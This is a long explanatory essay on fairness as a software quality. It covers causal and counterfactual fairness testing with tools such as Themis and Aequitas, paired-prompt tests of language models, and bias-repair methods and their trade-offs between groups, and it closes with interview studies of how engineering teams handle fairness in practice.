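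| Naive Bayes constrained on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression, unconstrained | 0.02% | 2.80% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Changing the gender in a record changed the prediction of the decision tree in the top row for 11 percent of the generated people, although the tree looks almost fair to women and men by its group score alone. The group score doesn't reflect these changes because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 59 out of 1,000 people got the better prediction only as men and 54 only as women, changing gender would change 113 predictions, but the gap between the groups would be only five people.

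The same tree changed its prediction for 38 percent of people when Themis changed their race. None of the standard programs scored above 2.8 percent on race, so the constraint on gender seems to have caused the discrimination by race. Similarly, the naive Bayes program was constrained on race and had a high score for gender. The decision tree result is a little less certain because Galhotra and colleagues could not get the original code and wrote their own version, though they checked that it reproduced the published results.

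### How many tests are enough

Imagine that the bank's testers sample 1,000 applicants to a new lending program, and that changing the group changes the decision for 62 of them. The estimated causal score is 6.2 percent, with a 95 percent margin of

1.96 × √(0.062 × 0.938 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The true score is therefore probably between 4.7 and 7.7 percent. If the bank's limit is 5 percent, the testers cannot yet tell whether the program meets it. They would need about 1,550 applicants to find out, assuming that the share stayed at 6.2 percent.

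In their pruning experiment, Galhotra and colleagues accepted a margin of five percentage points at 99 percent confidence. With those settings, Themis could stop after testing this program on about 155 applicants, and the estimated range for its score would be roughly 1 to 11 percent. That precision is enough to detect a score of 38 percent, but the range is too wide to show whether the program meets a limit of 5 percent.

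Sampling error also shows in the published scores. Galhotra and colleagues prove that a program's causal score can never be lower than its group score, yet for gender, the naive Bayes program constrained on race has a group score of 35.20 percent and a causal score of 34.50 percent. The decision tree's causal score for race is 38.40 percent in one experiment and 36.6 percent in another. These differences are harmless here, but they could change whether a program passes if its score is close to the limit.

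The 62 changed decisions refute strict causal fairness, though one would have been enough. The uncertainty comes from the 5 percent limit, which makes the requirement about a proportion.

Statistical parity concerns proportions, so a single run can't test it. The original loan program's gap of 30 points is exact for the 200 people it judged, but as an estimate for future applicants it has a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to show that the program would fail a five-point limit. Showing that a fairer program passes would take much more data. If both groups had approval rates of about 45 percent, the bank would need roughly 3,000 applicants in each group to reduce the margin to 2.5 points. Small subgroups are even harder to test, as in the earlier example, where the 20 percent approval rate for 50 black women has a margin of 11 points.

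Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. At 95 percent confidence, a tester who makes 20 comparisons should expect about one false alarm even if the program treats everyone alike. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but that makes real differences harder to detect. A payroll test that compares the program's answer with the correct wage avoids this problem, because the number of other wages checked doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

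### Testing without an oracle

Galhotra and colleagues say that causal testing needs no oracle, because "the equivalence of the output for the two inputs is itself the oracle". This is an advantage because the tester can check whether a program makes the same loan decision when the applicant's group changes, without having to know whether the applicant deserves the loan.

Engineers already used this approach, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output is hard to work out. *GenFair* (2025), which describes a fairness-testing method for language models, gives the example of a program that sorts a list. Reversing the list before sorting should not change the result, so a tester can detect a fault without knowing the right order.

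The rule about reversed lists follows from what sorting means, but the rule that a person's group should make no difference comes from a moral or legal judgement and does not hold everywhere. A program that helps to diagnose ovarian cancer, for example, ought to consider a patient's sex. With causal testing, testers do not have to judge each decision, but somebody still has to decide which attributes should not affect it.

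A test of this kind can detect only inconsistency. A sorting program that always returned an empty list would pass the reversal test, and a lending program that refused everyone would pass the causal test. Tests of equal opportunity still need an oracle to determine who deserves a loan.

When outputs are more complex than yes or no, the tester also has to decide how different two outputs must be to count as unequal. If a website shows two customers the same hotels in a different order, someone who knows the business must decide whether the difference matters. Galhotra and colleagues allow for this by having an expert supply a distance function, a rule that scores the difference between two outputs from 0 to 1.

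The survey *Fairness Testing* describes the oracle problem as harder for fairness than for ordinary software, because the tester must consider inputs and outputs from different groups together. Conflicting definitions of fairness add to the difficulty, since each may need its own oracle.

### Proxies and people who could not exist

The bank's original program reads only income, so its causal score is zero. Its group score in Themis would also be zero, even though the bank approved 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. That gap arose because the groups' real incomes differ, but Themis tests the program on imaginary applicants, whose incomes it generates at random from the same range for both groups.

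Galhotra and colleagues recognize this problem and use the term *apparent discrimination* for a score calculated on a limited set of inputs, such as a company's real customers. Themis can calculate this score if the tester supplies suitable records or describes how the real inputs are distributed. For the loan program, it would then report the 30-point gap. But it gives no margin of error for such scores, because they are only as reliable as the tester's reasons for thinking that the records represent the people the program will evaluate.

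Another remedy is to change the proxy along with the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactual fairness* does this by requiring the program to make the same decision about a person as it would if they had belonged to the other group. Suppose the bank's threshold is 30,000 and its analysts believe that discrimination by employers lowers incomes in group B by 6,000. An applicant in group B who earns 27,000 would have earned 33,000 in group A, so the program fails the test. If the analysts had put the effect at 2,000, the applicant would have earned only 29,000 in group A, and the program would have passed. The test can detect a proxy, but its result depends on a theory of how the groups came to differ, and testing the program cannot confirm that theory.

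Causal tests can also raise false alarms. A tester who changes "male" to "female" in a record that also lists the person as a husband creates a contradiction, and the program may respond to that rather than to the person's sex. Random generation makes this worse, because it can produce a 19-year-old with a doctorate and 20 years of work experience. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that attributes such as age and education are correlated, and that changing one without the other may create inputs unlike any in the real world.

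Failures on impossible records may still help a programmer find code that reads a sensitive attribute for no good reason, just as absurd inputs can expose ordinary bugs. But they do not show that the program has harmed anyone or will do so.

Even when every generated person is possible, the score depends on how common each kind of person is among them. A bank's program might change its decision for 20 percent of low earners and 2 percent of high earners when the tester changes their group. If the tester generates equal numbers of each, the score is 11 percent. If 80 percent of the bank's real applicants are low earners, the figure across all applicants is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 percent. Performance testers face the same problem when they choose a mix of requests to send to a website, and they solve it by recording what real users do.

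### Searching for unfair decisions

Random testing can waste many runs on applicants for whom the program behaves consistently. A year after Themis, the tool Aequitas introduced a two-phase search. It first tries random inputs until it finds some for which changing the sensitive attribute changes the output. It then looks for more by slightly changing the other fields of those inputs. If a program gives a woman and a man different outputs at an income of 29,900, it may well do so at 29,800 too, because many models give similar outputs for similar inputs.

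Many later tools follow this pattern but choose their test inputs more effectively. Some use the internal calculations of a neural network to steer inputs towards the boundary between approval and refusal, where a small change is most likely to alter the decision. More recent tools try to avoid test records that describe people who could not exist. LIMI, from 2023, uses a model trained to imitate real data so that its test records resemble real ones.

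Directed search suits strict causal fairness, which a single counterexample can disprove. It is a poor way to measure how often a program discriminates, because it deliberately seeks out unusual inputs. The 5,000 unfair pairs a tool finds may include most of the cases that matter, or they may come from a tiny share of the possible inputs that matches no actual applicant. Aequitas therefore also estimates the share of inputs affected.

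The survey covers 100 papers on fairness testing, 89 percent of them published since 2019. Most of the methods it lists for generating test inputs check causal fairness, which is easy to automate but cannot detect proxies. The survey also found no research on testing the parts of a system that do not use machine learning, although such tests would have been useful for E-Verify.

### Testing language models with paired prompts

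Much recent work tests language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. The tester sends two prompts that differ only in the group they mention and compares the replies.

In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) based their test cases on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international standard for software testing. Each test records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and a pass mark, which they liken to the thresholds in performance testing. Their tool turned 1,508 known stereotypes into 72,384 pairs of prompts, and they sent a sample of 10,858 pairs to GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A pair failed if the similarity of the two replies was below 0.9, where 1 means identical.

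Parziale and colleagues' result depended almost entirely on how they measured similarity. GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of the tests under a measure based on which words tend to occur together, but no more than about 6 percent under one based on a neural network. They chose the measure that flagged the most pairs. That is a weak reason, because a measure can flag more pairs by counting harmless differences. One of their examples pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men. Good answers to the two should differ. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference is a fairness bug, and they leave the final judgement to the tester.

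Questions with yes-or-no answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call-centre workers. All three work for Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software. They used 3,000 real transcripts, changed details such as a worker's name, politeness or past scores, and counted how often the answer to a question like "Did the agent greet the customer?" changed. Averaged over all the kinds of change, the share of answers that changed ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 percent across the models.

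They also reported a robustness baseline, a measure of how unstable each model's answers are in general. It changes how one should read the results:

| Model | Answers that changed | Robustness baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Instability could account for most of DeepSeek-R1's changes but none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, even though the two models look equally unfair in the middle column.

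### What random variation does to the verdict

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The causal test assumes that it will not. Take a model that approves a certain applicant 90 percent of the time. If a tester sends the identical prompt twice, the answers will differ with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A tester who changed the applicant's group between the two runs would therefore see 18 percent of the answers change even if the model ignored the group.

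Now suppose the model approves the applicant 90 percent of the time as a member of group A and 80 percent of the time as a member of group B. The paired answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Two runs of the same prompt differ with probability 0.18 for group A and 0.32 for group B, an average of 0.25. If the approval rates are p and q, changing the group adds only (p − q)² to that average, so a serious gap of ten percentage points raises the rate of changed answers by just one point. The tester would do better to send each prompt many times and compare the approval rates directly.

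The remedy of repeating prompts appeared earlier in *METAL* (2023), a framework for testing language models. One version of its fairness test leaves the prompt unchanged and measures how much the answers vary. But repetition does not remove every source of error, because a model's answers may also change because of differences in wording that have nothing to do with fairness.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 exam questions about patients. The model changed its answer on 14.9 percent of the questions when they changed the patient's gender, and on 14.1 percent when they instead paraphrased one sentence. The difference is about seven questions, which is too small to show that gender had any effect of its own.

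They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. They altered the patient's gender or the style of writing, and compared the effects with those of paraphrases that, where possible, changed a similar amount of text. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests found a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five concerned one model's response to more colourful language rather than to gender.

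Compared with repetitions of the original prompt, the altered prompts showed an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two in which the patient's gender had changed. In 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference in results.

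In one of their experiments, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent as paraphrases altered more of the text. Edit size may also have affected the call-centre study, in which changing a worker's name to suggest another ethnicity altered 6.0 percent of answers on average, and adding cues such as Spanish words raised the figure to 9.7 percent. The models may have reacted to the stronger signal of ethnicity or to the larger edit.

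These results do not show that language models are free of bias. A sample of 100 patients can miss a modest effect, and a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high. Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. If 14 of 100 answers change and all 14 are worse for women, that is discrimination, even if paraphrasing also changes 14 answers at random.

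Yang and colleagues did find bias when they tested whether swapping gender pushed models in a consistent direction. They asked models whether 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse, and swapped the gender in each. With the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet making a person female consistently shifted the model towards "nurse". If the model rated the two jobs equally likely, this shift would reduce the chance of "professor" from 50 to about 38 percent. The model was nearly certain about most of the biographies, so few answers changed.

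### Which testing practices carry over

Test planning works well for fairness, as it does for other qualities. Before testing starts, testers can check a plan for missing groups of people, much as they check for missing functions. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) describe a chat assistant they built to help with this check. When they gave it the test plan for a sign-language translator, one gap it flagged was the lack of tests with older signers.

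Regression tests also carry over if the team keeps the right ones. If a program always makes the same decision on the same record, testers can save every pair of records that once exposed unfair treatment and rerun it after each change. But these pairs would not detect the discrimination regression that Brun and Meliou warn about. When the bank's programmer adds postcodes, the two records in each pair have the same postcode and differ only in the applicant's group, so they still get matching decisions.

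The bank therefore also needs to rerun the program on a fixed set of past applicants. If approvals in group B fall from 30 to 24 while group A keeps its 60, the gap on those records has grown from 30 to 36 points. This comparison has no sampling error because both versions are run on the same records. The old version serves as the oracle, so the bank only has to agree that the gap should not grow without a good reason, and does not have to decide what gap would be fair. The test would still accept a program that had been unfair from the start, and the bank would have to update the records as its applicants changed. With a language model, testers would also need to repeat each prompt and compare rates, since one changed answer could be due to chance.

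In their 2022 survey, Soremekun and colleagues found little or no work on regression fairness bugs, even though regression testing looks like one of the easiest parts of ordinary testing to adopt. They also found little or no work on test adequacy, the question of when a team has tested enough.

Test adequacy is harder to transfer to fairness. Programmers often measure it by the share of the code that their tests run. Testing the bank's program with two applicants, one above the income threshold and one below, would run all the decision code but reveal nothing about the program's approval rates. Parziale and colleagues instead measured how many new words each additional prompt contributed, and settled on 12 prompts for each stereotype and purpose. That measures the prompts' variety, but a varied set can still omit the situation in which a model is unfair.

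Debugging methods apply only partly to fairness. A pair of records with different decisions makes a useful bug report, because a programmer can rerun both and trace where the calculations diverge. A gap in approval rates has no single failing case, so the bank's programmers can reproduce it only by rerunning all 200 applications, and the cause they will find is the income threshold that the bank asked for.

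## Whether repairing bias makes software better

When programmers correct a payroll program that miscalculates overtime, more people receive the right wage. If bias is a defect in the same sense, repairing it should also reduce a program's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, and they tested their own repair method. Other researchers have measured how such repairs affect different groups, and often found that one group gained while another lost.

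### The argument from unequal performance

According to Xiao and colleagues, older quality models treat performance and consistency as quality attributes. Fairness metrics such as the equal opportunity gap measure how much better a program performs for one group than for another. A biased program therefore performs badly for some people, which is a quality fault and a reason to repair the bias even for someone who rejects the moral argument. For example, if a repair improved COMPAS's predictions for black defendants, courts in mostly black areas could use the program without paying for a new one.

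The argument relies on two meanings of "performance". In FURPS, one of the models that Xiao and colleagues cite, the word covers speed and resource use, while machine learning researchers use it to mean the accuracy of predictions. But the argument still holds if one replaces "performance" with "correctness", which is on McCall's list, another that they cite. A lending program that wrongly refuses applicants is incorrect, and it is worse for the group it wrongly refuses more often.

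### How correlation tuning works

Xiao and colleagues' method, Correlation Tuning, changes the training data before a model learns from it. Let n₁₁ be the number of people in the advantaged group with the favourable label (such as "repaid") and n₁₀ the number in that group with the unfavourable label. Let n₀₁ and n₀₀ be the same numbers for the disadvantaged group. The phi coefficient measures how strongly group and label are correlated:

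φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(N₁ × N₀ × F × U)

N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the two groups, and F and U are the total numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels. To bring φ to zero, the method picks people at random from the advantaged group who have the favourable label, and records them as members of the disadvantaged group. The share of them that it has to move is

P = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / (n₁₁ × (n₀₀ + n₁₀))

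Suppose that in the bank's past records, 60 of 100 borrowers in group A repaid and 30 of 100 in group B did. Then φ is about 0.30 and P is 3,000 / 6,600, or 45 percent, so the method relabels 27 of the 60 good borrowers in group A as members of group B. The altered records have 33 good borrowers out of 73 in group A and 57 out of 127 in group B, which is 45 percent in each.

Proxies such as income can still carry the bias, so a second version of the method searches for the best share to move instead of using the formula. It minimises the sum

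(1 − F1) + (1 − accuracy) + SPD + AOD + EOD

F1 combines two measures of accuracy. SPD is the gap in statistical parity, EOD is the gap in equal opportunity, and AOD averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of deserving people who get the favourable outcome.

The method alters only the sensitive attribute, so it can affect only a model that reads that attribute. It would not change the bank's original program, which reads only income. It can also make a model favour members of group B over otherwise identical members of group A, which violates causal fairness.

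### What the repair achieved

Xiao and colleagues used five public datasets, two on medical care and one each on census incomes, reoffending and credit card debt. They tried to reduce bias on two sensitive attributes in each dataset, which made ten tasks. For each task they trained six kinds of model, repeated every experiment 20 times, and tested the models on the 30 percent of records they had held back.

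The second version of the method reduced SPD by 47 percent on average, AOD by 58 percent and EOD by 51 percent. It raised the true positive rate for disadvantaged groups by an average of 17.5 percent and hardly changed overall accuracy. The 17.5 percent is a relative rise, so a rate of 30 percent would become about 35 percent.

The advantaged groups could still lose. Xiao and colleagues do not report their true positive rates, but one can infer them from the other group's rate and the gap. These are the results for one model, a logistic regression that predicts who earns more than $50,000:

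| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women identified | 18% | 36% |
| High-earning men identified (inferred) | about 45% | about 36% |
| Gap in favourable predictions | 17 points | 6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 81% |

The model became much better at recognising high-earning women and worse at recognising high-earning men.

In the two credit card tasks, a higher true positive rate may not be a benefit. Xiao and colleagues list "no default" as the favourable outcome, but their true positive rate must refer to the customers who did default. Since 78 percent of the customers did not default, a model that recognised only about a fifth of that group could not reach the 81 percent accuracy they report. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) lists default as the favourable outcome in the same dataset. A higher rate for the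 disadvantaged group then means that the model correctly predicts default for more of its members.

A higher true positive rate also doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. In the version of the loan example where 50 of the 100 applicants in group B would repay, the program approves 30 of those 50 and nobody else, so it is right about 80 people. If the bank lowers the cut-off for group B and approves 20 more, of whom 10 would repay, the true positive rate rises from 60 to 80 percent. But the change replaces 10 wrongful refusals with 10 bad loans, so the program is still right about 80 people.

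Xiao and colleagues also suggest that repaired software works better in new places. Their experiments do not test this, because they split each dataset at random, so the training and test data came from the same population.

### A perfectly accurate program

The argument from unequal performance applies to equal opportunity but not to statistical parity. If the 90 people the loan program approves are exactly those who would repay, its true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups, despite the 30-point gap in approval rates.

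Dividing the 90 loans equally would close that gap, but the bank would refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not. Accuracy would fall from 100 to 85 percent. Only 45 of the 60 deserving applicants in group A would get a loan, compared with all 30 in group B, so the repair would create a 25-point gap in equal opportunity.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless include statistical parity among their measures of bias. The sum that their method minimises is more consistent with their argument. The perfectly accurate program scores 0.30 on this sum, and the version with equal approval rates scores about 0.80. Lower scores are better, so the method would select the original program.

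### When the records are biased

All these calculations assume that the records show who deserves the outcome. Suppose the bank's records contain loan officers' judgements instead of actual repayments. In group A, the officers correctly marked 60 applicants as creditworthy. In group B, 50 applicants are creditworthy and have similar finances, but the officers marked only 20 of them as creditworthy and rejected the other 30 out of prejudice, more or less at random.

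Suppose the records mark 20 of 50 applicants in group B as creditworthy, and the program cannot distinguish them from the other 30. If the program can tell the groups apart and tries to match the records, it will refuse all 50, because refusing them contradicts the records 20 times and approving them would contradict the records 30 times. If the bank then requires equal opportunity, the program must approve the 20, because it approves everyone marked creditworthy in group A. To do that, it has to approve all 50.

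| | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the requirement | 90% | 75% |
| With the requirement | 85% | 100% |

A tester who had only the records would conclude that fairness had lowered accuracy by five points, when it had removed every mistake. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl proved that this can happen. Sharma extended the result to other kinds of data and other fairness conditions in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023).

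The result depends on the kind of bias. If the officers had rejected everyone from one district, the program could learn to refuse that district and approve the 20 people marked creditworthy. It would then satisfy equal opportunity according to the records, but the other 30 would still go without loans. The bank would need evidence from outside its records, such as the repayments of a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

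Biased labels appear to be a serious problem in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately corrupted datasets and found that changing the disadvantaged group's favourable labels harmed fairness considerably more than removing some of its members from the data. The main effect was on that group's true positive rate.

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) introduced Fair-SMOTE, which deletes records whose labels it identifies as biased and balances the rest with artificial ones. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by 5.4 percent on average. The software may really have become less accurate, or the drop may partly reflect biased labels in the records they used to measure accuracy.

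### Who gains and who loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) directly examined the effects on each group in 256 combinations of eight repair methods and 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes rose significantly in 64 percent of the combinations and fell in 3 percent. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52 percent and rose in 7 percent.

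These are the average changes in the true positive rate, in percentage points, for five of the methods:

| Method | What it changes | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | The training process | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighting | The weight of each training record | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalized odds processing | The finished predictions | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | The training records | −3.5 | +8.1 |
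| FairMask | The sensitive attribute at prediction time | −1.4 | +1.5 |

Chen, Li and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, but the gains and losses do not always balance. Fair-SMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's rate by more than twice as many points as it lowered the other group's, while equalized odds processing lowered the other group's rate by more than it raised the disadvantaged group's. Equal changes in rates can also affect very different numbers of people. If 1,000 people in group A and 200 in group B merited a loan, then under reweighting's average effect, 58 people in group A would lose their loans and 11 in group B would gain one.

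These tasks did not limit the number of favourable predictions, so the advantaged group did not have to lose any. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore applied one of the methods, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group did about as well as under ordinary MirrorFair, and accuracy was similar in 28 of the 32 tasks. The drawback was about ten more favourable outcomes per 1,000 people.

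But the version that spared the advantaged group had a worse SPD in 16 tasks and a better SPD in only one, because it left a wider gap between the groups. An engineer who judged quality by SPD would choose the version that takes more away from the advantaged group.

Chen, Li and colleagues call their version a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This holds for the two groups' average outcomes, but it leaves out the lender. Ordinary MirrorFair raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate in 27 of the 32 tasks, and in lending each false positive is a loan the borrower will not repay. A bank that can fund only 90 loans could not use their version without denying loans to some people who would otherwise have received them.

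Earlier studies of programs that process images and text found a worse pattern, called levelling down, in which a repair closes the gap by harming the better-off group without helping the other. The fairness score improves, but the software is no better for either group. One explanation for levelling down is that the large models in these fields can satisfy a fairness condition almost perfectly on their training data but not on new cases.

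### Repairs that cause other faults

Repairing fairness bugs often makes software less accurate, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *MAAT* as introducing new "performance bugs". The average loss is small. Across the 11 methods that Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 2.1 percent for repairs on one attribute and by 2.4 percent for repairs on two. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found the trade-off between fairness and accuracy negligible, according to the IET's *machine learning decisions can be made both fair and accurate*.

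However, a small average can hide bad repairs. Chen, Sarro and colleagues compared each method with a deliberately crude alternative, which replaces more and more of a model's predictions with the most common answer. This makes the groups more equal only by making the model less useful for both. When the methods had to handle two attributes at once, they beat this alternative in only 52 percent of cases on average, and in 18 percent they made both fairness and performance worse.

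Repairing bias on one attribute also increased bias on another in 57.5 percent of cases, which confirms much more broadly the side effect that Brun and Meliou reported. One repair method decides the cases a model is least certain about in favour of the disadvantaged group. When engineers use it to repair bias by sex, uncertain cases involving white women get the favourable outcome and those involving non-white men do not, so the gap between races grows.

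The size of this problem depends on the method. Fair-SMOTE worsened bias on the other attribute in 88 percent of cases. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Fair-SMOTE nearly doubled the other attribute's SPD, while Correlation Tuning changed it by less than 1 percent.

Even with good methods, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) describes a technique that produces several models, each of which counts as optimal because none beats another on both fairness and accuracy.

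### A repair in use

Meta, which owns Facebook, made a repair of this kind under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements. Its system compares the mix of people who see an ad with the mix of people eligible to see it, and adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent must have a gender mismatch of no more than 10 percent.

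*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of identical ads, one run with the system and one without it. The system reduced the mismatch but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

The settlement's metric does not capture this loss, because it measures only each group's share of the times an ad appears. Suppose an ad reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women from an audience that is half female. Reaching 3,500 of each instead would remove the mismatch, but 500 fewer women would see the ad. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The loss therefore came from how Meta designed the repair.

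### Improvements and transfers

A repair can correct a real defect even if somebody loses from it. If a firm fixes a payroll program that overpays some workers, they lose money that it never owed them. We can judge repairs of bias in the same way. When a repair lowers the advantaged group's false positive rate, its members lose favourable outcomes they did not merit, whereas a fall in their true positive rate takes away outcomes they did merit. Chen, Li and colleagues found significant falls in the false positive rate in 46 percent of their combinations and in the true positive rate in 51 percent, so the methods they tested often did more than correct mistakes.

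A repair improves a program in the ordinary sense if the program then makes fewer mistakes about people, judged by the best available evidence and not only by the records it learned from. Giving the program better information is a promising way to do this. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that giving models more kinds of information about each person improved fairness by 38 percent on average and improved accuracy too. Adding more people to the training data did not improve fairness. The bank's use of payment history is a repair of this kind, because it reduces wrongful refusals from 40 to 10, and so is the extra database check in E-Verify. People who disagree about what fairness means can still agree that the earlier versions were defective.

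If the original program was accurate, changing approval rates from 60 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B to 45 percent for each transfers approvals from A to B. That transfer can be just, for instance if fewer people in group B can repay because of past discrimination. But the original program is defective only if equal rates are a requirement, and calling it defective doesn't justify that requirement.

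## Whether calling fairness a quality changes what engineers do

A bank can check its loan program for bias without first deciding whether the program is defective. Listing fairness among the program's qualities might be worthwhile just because it gets someone to run the check. Supporters of the label expect this effect, while critics expect engineers to treat the label as a formality.

### Two predictions

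Software teams already write quality requirements, assign testers and hold back releases that fail. Supporters expect these routines to cover fairness once it counts as a quality, so that nobody has to argue for it on every project. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, call fairness "an essential quality attribute" and list 28 practices drawn from 135 research papers. They began with 414 suggestions, but only 38 concerned requirements and six concerned maintenance, so an engineer who took the label seriously would find little advice for the start of a project or the years after release.

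Critics think the routine itself could do harm. Selbst and colleagues warned that a team may stop looking for unfairness once its program satisfies a formula. For example, the bank's manager might ask for a fairness check by Friday. If the program passes the causal test, the manager might record that it is fair without anyone looking at the approval rates.

Both predictions could be true of the same bank, which might add a fairness test and then have less reason to look further. Counting fairness tests would therefore favour the supporters even if the critics were right. Researchers would learn more by checking whether teams find problems that their chosen measure does not cover, and whether they delay a release when the measure shows a problem. They would also have to compare otherwise similar teams before crediting the label with any difference.

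### Practice in 2019

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Their results provide a baseline from the early years of calling fairness a software quality. Only 21 percent of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36 percent said "not at all".

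The interviewees often said that their teams looked for security risks before anyone complained, but usually investigated unfairness after a customer complaint or a critical news story. One engineer said that a team finds out about fairness problems when "someone raises hell online". Most interviewees said that their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time.

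Few teams had tools for routine fairness checks. Holstein and colleagues asked roughly 70 of the survey respondents about metrics and automated tests. Of these, 23 percent said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20 percent said the same of automated fairness tests. One interviewee said that developers had a checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness.

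These figures may be too favourable. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and looked for interviewees on teams whose products had already received bad press, so they probably reached people who cared more about fairness than most.

### Later interviews

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. Most of them could explain what fairness meant, although some at first confused it with accuracy. Far fewer acted on it:

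| What practitioners reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |
| Treated fairness as negotiable against those goals | 6 |
| Treated fairness as a core value | 4 |
| Put missing features before fairness | 16 |
| Had no technique for promoting fairness | 11 |
| Had no official record of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Used explicit fairness metrics | 3 |

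One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said they faced no trade-off because the project had no fairness requirement. A few said they would extend a deadline if they could not guarantee fairness. Others would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, which at least gives the customer a chance to object.

Some of the 26 worked on subjects such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where leaving fairness out may have been reasonable. The table therefore can't show how often teams neglect fairness in software used to judge people.

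*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* looks more closely at one employer, a South American software company with 1,200 staff. In June and early July 2024, the researchers interviewed 22 people from four AI projects: a sign-language translator, a facial recognition system, an educational tool based on language models, and prediction software for the energy industry. They began with the testers, but found that other people did much of the fairness testing, so they widened the study to include them. The 22 people interviewed included nine data scientists and four testers.

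The teams mostly improvised. Data scientists ran a model, looked at the results, adjusted the model or its data, and ran it again. Testers helped mainly by suggesting scenarios. On one project, people altered images by changing participants' shirts, positions and hands. Others created artificial examples of people who were missing from the data. Several participants said pressure for quick results had kept them from examining bias in depth.

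This fits poorly with the supporters' prediction, because the company had quality specialists who played only a minor part. The teams treated bias mainly as a data problem for the data scientists to handle. Supporters could reply that responsibility for fairness had at least spread across several roles, as Brun and Meliou wanted. But a task that several people share informally is easy to drop when time runs short, and a formal place in the test plan might have protected the fairness work.

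Many practitioners in both studies, including 11 of the 26 in the international study, also relied on ordinary measures of accuracy to judge fairness. An overall accuracy figure can hide a large gap between groups, as E-Verify's did.

### What has changed since 2019

In 2019, 36 percent of respondents said their teams gave fairness no priority. In a later group, 16 of 26 left it out of their trade-offs. These figures cannot establish a trend, because the researchers asked different questions of very different groups.

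The tools have improved. Holstein and colleagues wrote that researchers were starting to package fairness toolkits and try them out with practitioners. In a survey of 117 practitioners in 2023, at least 60 percent had some experience with each of five such tools. The survey was open only to people who had worked on projects where fairness mattered, so the share among all engineers is surely lower.

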